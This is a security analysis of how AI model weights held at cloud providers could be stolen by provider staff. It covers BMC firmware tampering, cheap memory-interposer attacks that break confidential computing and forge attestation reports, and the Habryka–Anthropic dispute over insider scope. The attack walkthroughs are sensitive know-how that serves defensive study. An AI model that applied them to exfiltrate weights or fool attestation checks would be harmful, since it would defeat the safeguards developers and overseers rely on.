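With approval, engineers can still repair faults that nobody can reproduce on test hardware, which are the faults AWS's design handles worst. But the customer must also trust the engineer during each session, the manager who decides what counts as an emergency, and the software that triggers approval requests. For a machine that holds valuable weights, a developer could refuse all memory copies in advance and accept that some faults will take longer to repair. Microsoft and Google also rent servers with confidential computing, which is meant to protect against an engineer who controls the hypervisor.

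### Bare-metal servers and the provider's BMC

Some AI developers rent bare-metal servers, where the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware without the provider's hypervisor. This can improve performance, and it removes the program through which an engineer could read a virtual machine's memory. But the provider still has to restart the server, reinstall its software and pass it on to the next customer. It usually does this through the BMC.

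In February 2019 Eclypsium, an American firmware security firm, showed that changes to a BMC can remain when a server passes between customers. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, flipped a single bit in the BMC's firmware, a harmless change, and added a BMC user account. They then returned the server and rented machines until they got the same one back, which they recognised by its serial number.

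IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. An attacker could have left harmful firmware in the same way and waited for the next customer. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne. IBM rated it low severity, while Eclypsium considered it critical. IBM said it had responded by reinstalling the factory firmware on every BMC, erasing the logs and changing the passwords before a server went to another customer.

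Cloudborne was an attack by one customer on the next customer to rent the same server. The provider's engineers don't need this attack, because they may already have a BMC login for their job, and the customer often can't see the firmware they install.

Reinstalling firmware helps only if the BMC rejects altered images. In September 2025 Binarly, another firmware security firm, disclosed two ways around that check on Supermicro's server boards. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could install an altered image that passed as properly signed. One method also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust. Supermicro issued fixes, but operators have to install them on each server.

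Attackers can exploit other flaws without an administrator's login. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed one such flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software made by the American company AMI and used by several server makers. An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface could bypass the login and take control of the server. The affected servers included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight GPUs for AI work. In June CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

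On AWS's bare-metal servers, the Nitro Security Chip prevents the customer's processors from changing the firmware. The Nitro Controller still operates the board through a private connection to the BMC, so AWS keeps control, but its staff work through the same limited requests. A smaller provider that buys standard servers may have nothing comparable. A developer renting from one can ask who holds BMC logins, whether each customer has a separate management network, and whether it can compare the installed firmware with the manufacturer's published version. The comparison should use a hardware root of trust outside the BMC, since a BMC with altered firmware can misreport its own state.

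## What physical access can do to encrypted memory: the 2025 interposer experiments

AWS's Nitro design removes the engineer's login, but a technician can still open a server and reach the memory modules that the weights pass through. Confidential computing tries to make that memory unreadable to anyone at the provider. The processor encrypts the memory of one program or virtual machine, keeps the host's administrators out of it, and signs a statement about the software inside. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this protection: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three put inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory.

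### How a developer can use a machine it does not trust

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits AI better because the developer can run its existing software inside one with few changes.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns, using a key that stays inside the processor. A cold boot attack would yield only scrambled data, called ciphertext. The processor also stops the hypervisor from reading the protected memory in unencrypted form, so an engineer's snapshot contains nothing useful. The provider can still shut down the virtual machine or refuse to start it.

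Before it hands over anything valuable, the developer has to know that this protection is switched on. Attestation gives it the evidence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, copies the encrypted files to the provider's storage, and keeps the key on a server under its own control.
2. A confidential virtual machine starts at the provider, and the processor records a hash of the software it loads.
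3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the hash and a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
4. The key server checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, and the hash against the value the developer expects. The random number shows that the report is new.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key, so that only this virtual machine can open it. The weights then become readable only in protected memory.

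The developer no longer has to trust the provider's engineers, but it has to trust the chipmaker and rely on the attestation keys, which sign the reports, staying secret. Someone who copies one of these keys can sign a report describing a protected machine that doesn't exist. The key server would then send them the key that decrypts the weights.

### Why repeated ciphertext leaks information

The processors in these experiments encrypt memory deterministically, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the input includes the physical address as well as the data and the key:

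ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same value produces different ciphertext at each address where a program stores it. But if the program writes the same value to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is identical both times.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores a yes-or-no answer at one address. Someone watching the connection sees one of two ciphertexts each time, so he can tell when the answer changes. If he learns one answer some other way, he can read all the others without the key. Intel similarly describes WireTap as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into readable data.

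The dictionary has to be small because a 16-byte encryption block can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values, too many to list. Cryptographic keys are still a good target because programs process them in small pieces. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that makes a digital signature by choosing entries from a small table according to successive bits of a secret number. If the table has 16 entries, each match between a ciphertext and an entry reveals four bits, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows the secret number behind one such signature can calculate the signer's private key.

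Model weights seem to be a harder target. A block holds sixteen one-byte weights, which have too many possible combinations for a dictionary, and a program that answers users' requests reads its weights repeatedly without changing them. They may still not be safe. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 project called HyperTheft extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. An attacker who gets the right key also doesn't need to read the weights from memory.

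Chipmakers can avoid the problem by making the encryption also depend on something that changes with every write, so that repeated data no longer produces repeated ciphertext. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers worked this way, but was discontinued, partly for performance reasons according to *TEE Anchor*. Chuang and colleagues write that the change to deterministic encryption was meant to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The older limit would have been far too small for a trillion-parameter model.

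### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

An interposer is a device that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can record the traffic or interfere with it. WireTap and TEE.fail used interposers to record traffic, while Battering RAM used one to interfere with it.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the British universities of Birmingham and Durham developed Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek. It uses aliasing, in which two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The processor controls who may use each address but cannot directly check which location the address leads to. If an address that the attacker may use leads to the victim's data, the processor's access control no longer protects that data. Intel says the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX was protecting. AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that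 the method could also compromise the secrecy and integrity of a customer's virtual machine.

Some of the same researchers disclosed BadRAM, an earlier aliasing attack on AMD processors, in late 2024. One defence is to search for aliases when the server starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on a different attack against AMD processors, notes that Battering RAM evaded this kind of check. A clean result at start-up therefore doesn't rule out aliasing later.

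WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered attestation keys from SGX. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with these keys can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without SGX's protection. They used forged attestation reports to obtain encryption keys from Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that rely on SGX to keep customers' data private.

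TEE.fail, from largely the same team, extended the method to DDR5, the newer memory used in current servers. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. On the Intel machine they extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign false SGX or TDX reports for any computer. They also took a private key directly from an enclave on the Secret network, so protecting Intel's attestation software alone would not solve the problem.

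Ciphertext hiding on AMD's Zen 5 processors stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. It blocks software-only attacks, but a probe on the memory connection bypasses it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
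|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX; AMD with SEV-SNP | Third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon and Xeon 6, with SGX or TDX; AMD Zen 5 with SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access and time | Limited physical access, plus privileged software | Physical access and control of the host's software; about 45 minutes | Physical access and a modified operating system; about three minutes |
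| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | Attestation keys and forged reports | Attestation and application keys, and forged reports |

The costs are better established than the times. KU Leuven gives the price of its module, and Chuang and colleagues say a hobbyist can assemble their setup from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The 45-minute figure for WireTap comes from *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a brief summary of press coverage. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news article that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", but the passage doesn't explain whether the three minutes include opening the server and fitting the device, and they can hardly include preparing the operating system. The list of Intel processors affected by TEE.fail comes from Intel's security announcement,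 *TEE.fail* (2025).

### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia's GPUs

A GPU in Nvidia's confidential mode can sign its own attestation report, but Nvidia's design also depends on the main processor. In a comparison of such systems, *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) lists a confidential virtual machine and a trusted driver among the things that an H100 customer has to trust.

TEE.fail exploited this dependence. A GPU's report can show that a genuine Nvidia chip is running somewhere in confidential mode. The customer also needs to know that this chip is attached to the machine that will receive the data, and relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm it. Once the researchers could forge the virtual machine's report, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built on Phala's dstack toolkit, one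 of them a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran unprotected.

TEE.fail defeats the assurance a customer gets from attestation of Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues do not describe extracting a key from an Nvidia chip or reading the memory of a GPU that was really in confidential mode, so TEE.fail gives a technician no demonstrated way to read a developer's weights already on such a GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article, describes the result more broadly, saying that TEE.fail defeats the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing.

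The developer is more exposed before that point. Its key server might accept a forged report and send the weights' key to an unprotected machine, whose operator can then copy the weights by ordinary means. An attacker might also try to extract the private key that a real confidential virtual machine uses to receive the weights' key. The extraction of Secret's key suggests that this is possible, although nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated it on an AI cluster.

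### Attacks that Intel and AMD exclude

Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel said it had stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for Battering RAM or WireTap, and said after TEE.fail that its position had not changed. AMD likewise said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

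This is a normal division of work between a chipmaker and a data centre, which is supposed to keep attackers away from the hardware. But it leaves a gap for a developer that rents a cluster, because the technicians and field engineers already inside the data centre are among the people the developer hoped it wouldn't have to trust. Chuang and colleagues found the same gap in blockchain networks, some of which accept computers from anyone, anywhere, based on an attestation report.

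Some Intel processors, including the fifth-generation Xeon, have an optional mode that adds an integrity check to encrypted memory. Intel says this can provide additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It should do little against a device that only observes memory traffic, because the device changes nothing that the check could detect.

AMD will sometimes fix a flaw it regards as out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the small security processor that manages SEV-SNP. In December 2025, AMD released firmware fixes for several series of its server processors as an extra layer of defence. New firmware doesn't give the same protection against listening on the memory connection. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption circuits in its existing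 processors. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, still described waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, August 2026) takes aliasing further, with an attack on Arm processors that starts from an ordinary program without administrator rights. The attack defeated TrustZone, Arm's long-established protected mode. AI servers use a different protection, so the attack doesn't directly threaten the clusters discussed here. But it weakens the argument that an attacker with a device attached to the memory must also control the operating system.

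### The obstacles for a technician

A technician in a data hall works under worse conditions than a researcher in a laboratory. Staff normally have to shut a server down to change anything in its memory slots. The shutdown interrupts the customer's job and wipes the memory, so the technician has to wait until the developer's software attests again and reloads the weights. A real repair would provide a reason for the shutdown, though.

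The technician also has to leave the device in place unnoticed. TEE.fail used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals, which would be conspicuous in a crowded rack. Battering RAM's module costs too little to include one and would presumably be easier to hide. Either device could make the server unstable, and another technician would then open it.

The need to control the software may be a greater obstacle. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX to work, and the TEE.fail equipment could observe only one channel, so the researchers altered the operating system to make the data they wanted pass through that channel. A technician without a login would need help from an engineer who has one, and on a server with no operator login there may be nobody who can help. Removing the login and encrypting the memory protect against different people,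 so a developer benefits from having both.

If he leaves the device in the server, he has to return for it or risk someone else finding it. With TEE.fail, however, he needs to succeed only once, because the stolen key can still be used to sign acceptable reports after he removes the equipment, until the chipmaker revokes the key or the developer stops accepting it.

An attacker could also avoid the data hall. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, he could use a key extracted from his own server, working in private for as long as he wanted. He would still have to get his forged report to the key server in place of a real one. An engineer who decides where the provider starts customers' virtual machines might be able to arrange that.

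### Proof of a machine's location and identity

To guard against keys taken from machines elsewhere, Chuang and colleagues recommend two checks. The key server can require proof that the machine is in a trusted data centre, or it can release keys only to listed individual processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain networks are already adopting these checks. Intel's certificates can support them, because the company that owns a machine can show during attestation which platform certificates it holds. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is a research design for showing which data centre a confidential virtual machine is running in, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines.

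A list of approved processors would stop an attacker who has only a key from his own server. It gives less protection against a technician who works on the approved machines, because he could extract a key from one of them and forge reports that carry an identity on the list. The developer therefore also needs a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with a machine since it was added to the list.

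Keys can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. A developer could leave affected processor models off its list.

### Tamper detection and inspection after repairs

Many servers have a switch that detects when someone opens the lid. The BMC usually records the event, so an engineer with a BMC login might be able to delete the record. A provider can send the signal to a separate system that neither the technicians nor the server engineers control. Numbered seals are another cheap option, as long as someone checks the numbers and the technicians can't get spare seals.

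Some hardware goes further and erases its keys when someone opens it. Banks have long used such security modules to store cryptographic keys, but the weights of a large model need much more memory and computing power than these modules have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more than 20 leaders and experts consulted ranked confidential computing for AI systems fourth in importance among the goals they considered, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Both are goals for future work, and several of the paper's authors work for a security company that could profit from the recommendations.

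Legitimate repairs will cause most of the alarms. If staff open each of 1,000 servers twice a year, the detection system will report more than five openings a day. The provider can compare each opening with a repair ticket, as it can with engineers' logins, but a ticket for a failed fan doesn't show what else the technician did while the lid was open.

The server therefore has to be inspected after the repair. Before anyone closes the lid, the provider can have someone who did not do the repair photograph the memory slots and compare them with a reference picture. An interposer would be visible as an extra part. The developer can also remove the processor from its list of approved processors as soon as someone opens the server, and restore it only after the inspection, so that the server receives no new key to the weights in the meantime. The inspection would not reveal a device hidden inside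 a replacement module or circuit board, so the provider also has to control where its spare parts come from.

### Accelerators that do not rely on the main processor

TEE.fail could misuse an Nvidia report because the GPU's protection depended on the main processor. A year earlier, Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, had designed Ascend-CC to remove this dependence. It treats everything outside the accelerator as hostile, including the main processor, the hypervisor and the drivers.

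The accelerator has its own root of trust and proves its identity directly to the developer, who sends it encrypted weights. Before decrypting anything, it blocks the server from reading the relevant part of its memory. It also checks the server's list of tasks, since a dishonest operator could have added one that copies the weights out. It then runs the model and encrypts the results before the server can collect them. The weights are never readable in the server's memory, so an interposer there would pick up only data that the developer had already encrypted. The developer doesn't ask for a report from the main processor, so forging one would not help an attacker either.

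The researchers built a prototype by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, without changing the chip. With long inputs, it slowed a language model with 125 million parameters by 0.91 per cent and one with 8 billion by 0.028 per cent. The slowdown would be easy to accept if it stayed this small for larger models.

The design does not cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power use or similar traces. It also relies on the accelerator itself being sound, so it does not protect against someone who extracts the secret from the accelerator's root of trust. The tests used models of up to 13 billion parameters on an accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 32 such accelerators for its weights alone, and the developer would need encrypted links between them.

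## Are a cloud provider's staff insiders? The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 promise

Ascend-CC is designed to keep a model's weights from the people who run the machines, but most AI developers cannot yet rent accelerators that do this. A developer that promises to protect its weights from thieves therefore has to decide whether the promise covers those people. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made such a promise in 2025 and named corporate spies among the attackers it would withstand. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking the promise, because executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have someone take the weights from their own data centres. Anthropic's staff replied that the promise did not cover this threat, and much of the dispute was about what "insider" meant.

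### What Anthropic promised

The promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. One trigger for the set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

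Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not rule that out. If Anthropic then failed to show that it met the ASL-3 standard, it had to restrict the model's release and its own further training.

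The security part of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy sorts the attackers as follows.

| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | Broad campaigns that do not single out Anthropic | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Other outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
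| Insiders | Those without access to systems that process model weights | Those who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone working for a state |

Anthropic calls the risk from insiders without this access "basic" and the risk from those with it "sophisticated". The terms describe access rather than skill, so even a trainee poses a sophisticated risk if they can request an hour on a server that holds the weights.

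Anthropic's policy began excluding sophisticated insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Until then, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. According to the policy's changelog, the weapons danger at ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that relatively few "employees" might be capable of stealing the model.

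### Protections for weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls when it activated ASL-3. Under one of them, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic. It expects to eventually tighten them enough that a thief would find it very hard to copy out a model before somebody noticed.

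A provider's technician might never encounter either control, because he can open a server for repair without Anthropic's approval and carry a drive out by hand.

Anthropic also lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers as a form of supply chain attack. It requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests and "insider threat protections", but does not explain how it checks that they do. Its summary of physical attacks mentions break-ins at offices and coercion of employees, but not data centres.

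### Habryka's argument

Habryka sent Anthropic an approximate version of his argument one or two months before he published it in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and this includes teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Those companies run Claude, with weights that ASL-3 covers, in many of their ordinary data centres.
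3. A senior executive could get a team to the machines unnoticed, for example by having staff make small changes to access logs or set up a new Claude server on a machine of the team's choice.
4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against an attacker that it promised to withstand.

Habryka objected that Anthropic seemed to be following a different policy from the one it had written down, though he did not consider its choice especially reckless. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about 6 per cent likely that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If that happened, he expected a scandal roughly as big as Volkswagen's over cheating on emissions tests.

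A constant 6 per cent annual chance, independent from year to year, would grow to about 27 per cent over five years. This figure measures the danger. It doesn't show whether Anthropic kept its word, because a company can fail to meet a standard of protection even if nobody ever attacks it. Nearly a year without a publicly known attempt is also weak evidence that the protection works.

On the day Habryka published, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. He added a postscript suggesting that this made the breach much worse. He understood Microsoft's data centre security to be weaker than Amazon's or Google's, which might let in attackers from outside the three companies too. He offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation and said he was "really not confident" of the point.

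### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, commented under Habryka's post that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was keeping its promise. Clinton replied briefly by email that the 14 May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

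The two answers are compatible if Anthropic applies the same protections everywhere but does not design them to stop sophisticated insiders. Someone who read only the first answer could easily conclude that the providers' own staff could not take the weights.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said the threat was out of scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. At the current level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought Habryka's scenario added little to that risk.

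Karnofsky gave two reasons for counting a provider's staff as insiders. People with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company already has an interest in keeping this group small and vetted. The second reason is weaker for a rented cluster, where Anthropic has that interest but the provider hires and vets the technicians.

He also cited CISA's definition of an insider, which covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources. Its examples include vendors, custodians and repair workers who have a badge. By this definition, a data centre technician is clearly the provider's insider. The technician is also Anthropic's insider only if a rented server counts as Anthropic's resource, which the definition does not settle.

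### Access to the weights and access to the machines

Later in the discussion, Karnofsky explained that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy instead refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and he wrote that he did not know why.

The difference matters because many people work on machines without permission to read the data on them. A technician may be allowed to replace a server's fan, and a cloud engineer may have a login for repairs, but neither is normally allowed to copy a customer's model. How the policy treats these workers depends on which reading is used.

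| Who is an insider, and who is a sophisticated one | A provider's technician or executive without permission to handle the weights |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff are insiders, as Habryka read the policy | An outsider, in scope when acting for a corporate espionage team |
| Insiders include the provider's staff, and access to the machines makes them sophisticated | A sophisticated insider, out of scope |
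| Insiders include the provider's staff, but only authorised access to the weights makes them sophisticated, as Karnofsky explained | Not a sophisticated insider, so in scope |

Habryka noticed that Karnofsky's explanation supported Habryka's case, because an executive with no authorised access to the weights fell outside the exclusion for sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had therefore promised to withstand a theft ordered by such an executive. Karnofsky then fell back on a technical point, guessing that people who could log in to the machines without permission to read the weights would find it quite difficult to copy them out, but he said he was not personally confident of this.

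Anthropic could avoid the problem by saying that the heads of its providers do have authorised access. Habryka wondered whether Anthropic meant this, and pointed out that the chief executive of a rival AI company could then download Claude's weights and study their design without Anthropic regarding it as a security incident.

The number of insiders also varies widely between the readings. Habryka estimated that there would be 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders if the term covered everyone with access to the machines, at any company. The people he had asked expected 50 to 100, based on their own reading of the policy. He gave no breakdown for the larger number, and Karnofsky disputed it, saying that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside. But Karnofsky was counting people with authorised access to the weights, so the two men were estimating different groups.

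The risk grows with the size of the group. If one person in a thousand would steal the weights for money, there is about a 7 per cent chance that a group of 75 contains at least one, and about a 92 per cent chance that a group of 2,500 does. Many willing technicians would still fail, because they may lack the necessary skill or accomplices.

### The better reading of the policy

Version 2.2 fits Habryka's reading of "insider" better than Anthropic's. It lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and a footnote to that phrase defines basic and sophisticated insiders. The changelog gives the small number of employees as a reason for the exclusion, which makes little sense if the exclusion also covers thousands of people at other companies. Habryka was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

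Anthropic has some support for the broader meaning of "insider" in its own activation document. The document required providers to have "insider threat protections", where "insider" clearly included people who did not work at Anthropic. But these people were insiders at the providers, which does not make them insiders at Anthropic.

The exception for about ten well-resourced groups may be a better defence, although neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on it. Habryka rejected it because the attack he described would need no unknown software flaw and no state support. He also thought that any list long enough to include Amazon and Google would contain many more than ten organisations. The second objection has some force, but the first is weaker because the exception depends on a group's capabilities rather than its method. Google's Project Zero team has searched for unknown flaws in widely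 used software for years, and all three companies have more money than many states.

Anthropic also promised protection only against "most attackers", so it could fail to stop one unusually well-placed team and still be highly protected against most of the attackers on its list.

Under version 2.2, where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of its chief executive or of the employee responsible for the policy, and it aims to remove the ambiguity in the next update. Anthropic could therefore adopt Karnofsky's reading without breaking its own rules. An outsider who had relied on the ordinary meaning of the words could not challenge that decision under the policy.

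### The facts behind the argument

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) confirms that customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, which requires ASL-3 protections, through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Habryka inferred the large number of data centres from the many regions where these providers offer Claude. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a provider can pass a request from one region to machines in another.

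It is harder to say whether physical access is enough. The interposer experiments of 2025 showed that cheap equipment can defeat memory encryption on some servers, but nobody has publicly used it to take a large model's weights from a working AI cluster. A team backed by an executive would have advantages that a lone technician lacks, including time, spare machines and engineers who control the software. Google and Amazon also design some of the accelerators that run Claude and write the low-level software for them. An executive's team might not need to open a server, so Habryka's claim about extraction seems more plausible for such a team than for a dishonest repair worker.

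Nobody outside the companies can check whether an executive could organise the theft unnoticed. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in the data centres or entry logs that the provider could not alter. Even with them, he argued, Anthropic could hardly confirm that the provider was telling the truth about where the servers were. Clinton neither confirmed nor denied any of this, and Habryka accepted that publishing the details could help attackers. AWS says its staff cannot log in to servers built on its Nitro design, but the independent review of that design did not cover physical security.

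There is also no public evidence on whether the three companies have teams capable of such a theft. Habryka's 50 per cent and Karnofsky's doubts are both guesses. However, a few hardware engineers already at the company could have the necessary skills, so an executive would not need a standing team of spies.

Habryka made a good case that Anthropic's wording promised more than the company intended. But he did not show that a provider could take the weights, and his "probably" depends on a technical judgment outsiders cannot test.

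### What changed in 2026

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. Habryka had suggested three, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or a definition of "insider".

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic calls it a comprehensive rewrite, built around published safety goals and regular risk reports. The first risk report adopts none of Habryka's suggestions. It still includes corporate espionage teams in its scope and excludes sophisticated insiders. Its definition of these insiders still depends on access to "systems that process model weights", without specifying who employs them or whether they have permission to handle the weights.

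The status of the promise did change. ASL-3 safeguards now "aim to be" highly protective against most attackers, and an outsider would find it harder to show that Anthropic had broken an aim than a commitment with stated consequences. Anthropic says in the report that it found its earlier lists of required controls overly rigid, and that it keeps the term ASL-3 because it is a useful description. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary thezvi published when the new version appeared, describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

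The February report also lists ten notable controls, several of which concern Anthropic's own people and equipment. For example, only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to the systems that contain the weights. This should stop a provider's engineer from logging in as an Anthropic employee, but not from using the provider's own tools.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, sophisticated insiders remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet withstand them. Anthropic also warns in the report that the weights become more exposed as it starts using new computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. This is close to Habryka's concern, but it does not settle whether those providers' employees count as insiders. Anthropic removed caveats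 about six of its ten listed controls from the public version without identifying which six.

By then Anthropic was recommending a stricter standard to the whole industry. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, version 3.4 of the policy says that theft of model weights should not significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic does not claim to meet this standard. If "insiders" includes the providers' staff, meeting it would require the kind of protection that Habryka thought Anthropic had already promised.

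The August report also describes an abuse of access by people at other companies, though not at a cloud provider. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but it found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web.

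### What other companies say about data centre staff

OpenAI has been more specific than Anthropic about data centre staff, though in a proposal rather than a promise. In May 2024 it published a list of security measures that it thought advanced AI would need. To guard against insiders at data centres, it proposed constant monitoring, two-person rules, and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. It also wanted accelerators that could prove their identity and keep model weights encrypted until the weights reached the chip. OpenAI did not say that its own providers already did all this.

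Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. It therefore leaves unclear, as RAND does, whether a cloud provider's technician counts as an insider. This matters less for Google's own models, because Google runs most of its data centres itself and the technicians there are its own insiders.

Microsoft is in a similar position. The framework it published in February 2025 calls for protecting the company's own high-risk models from insider threats, including by limiting who can access the weights. A developer that rents machines from Microsoft needs a different assurance, that Microsoft's staff and executives cannot take the developer's model.

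Amazon comes closest to giving that assurance. Its framework, also from February 2025, relies on the Nitro System to protect the models Amazon trains and runs, and AWS tells customers that Nitro and Mantle keep its operators out. These statements concern operators who use the system as AWS designed it, and don't directly address Habryka's question about an executive who orders staff to change the system or open the machines.

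## Draft standards for cluster staff: the SL5 standard and NIST SP 800-239

Anthropic and Habryka disagreed partly because Anthropic's promise left open whose employees counted as insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) avoids that question by sorting people by what they can access. The March 2026 draft proposes rules for reaching SL5, RAND's highest security level. In July, NIST published a draft on AI data centres that names insiders as a critical risk but leaves the people who operate the buildings to a separate project.

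### The Task Force and the cluster it has in mind

Thiergart and her co-authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and linked to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The task force has a working group on personnel security, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 technical specialists took part, including engineers from AI developers and colocation companies. The draft's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka for Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief information security officer, but contributors may not endorse everything in the draft, according to its own disclaimer.

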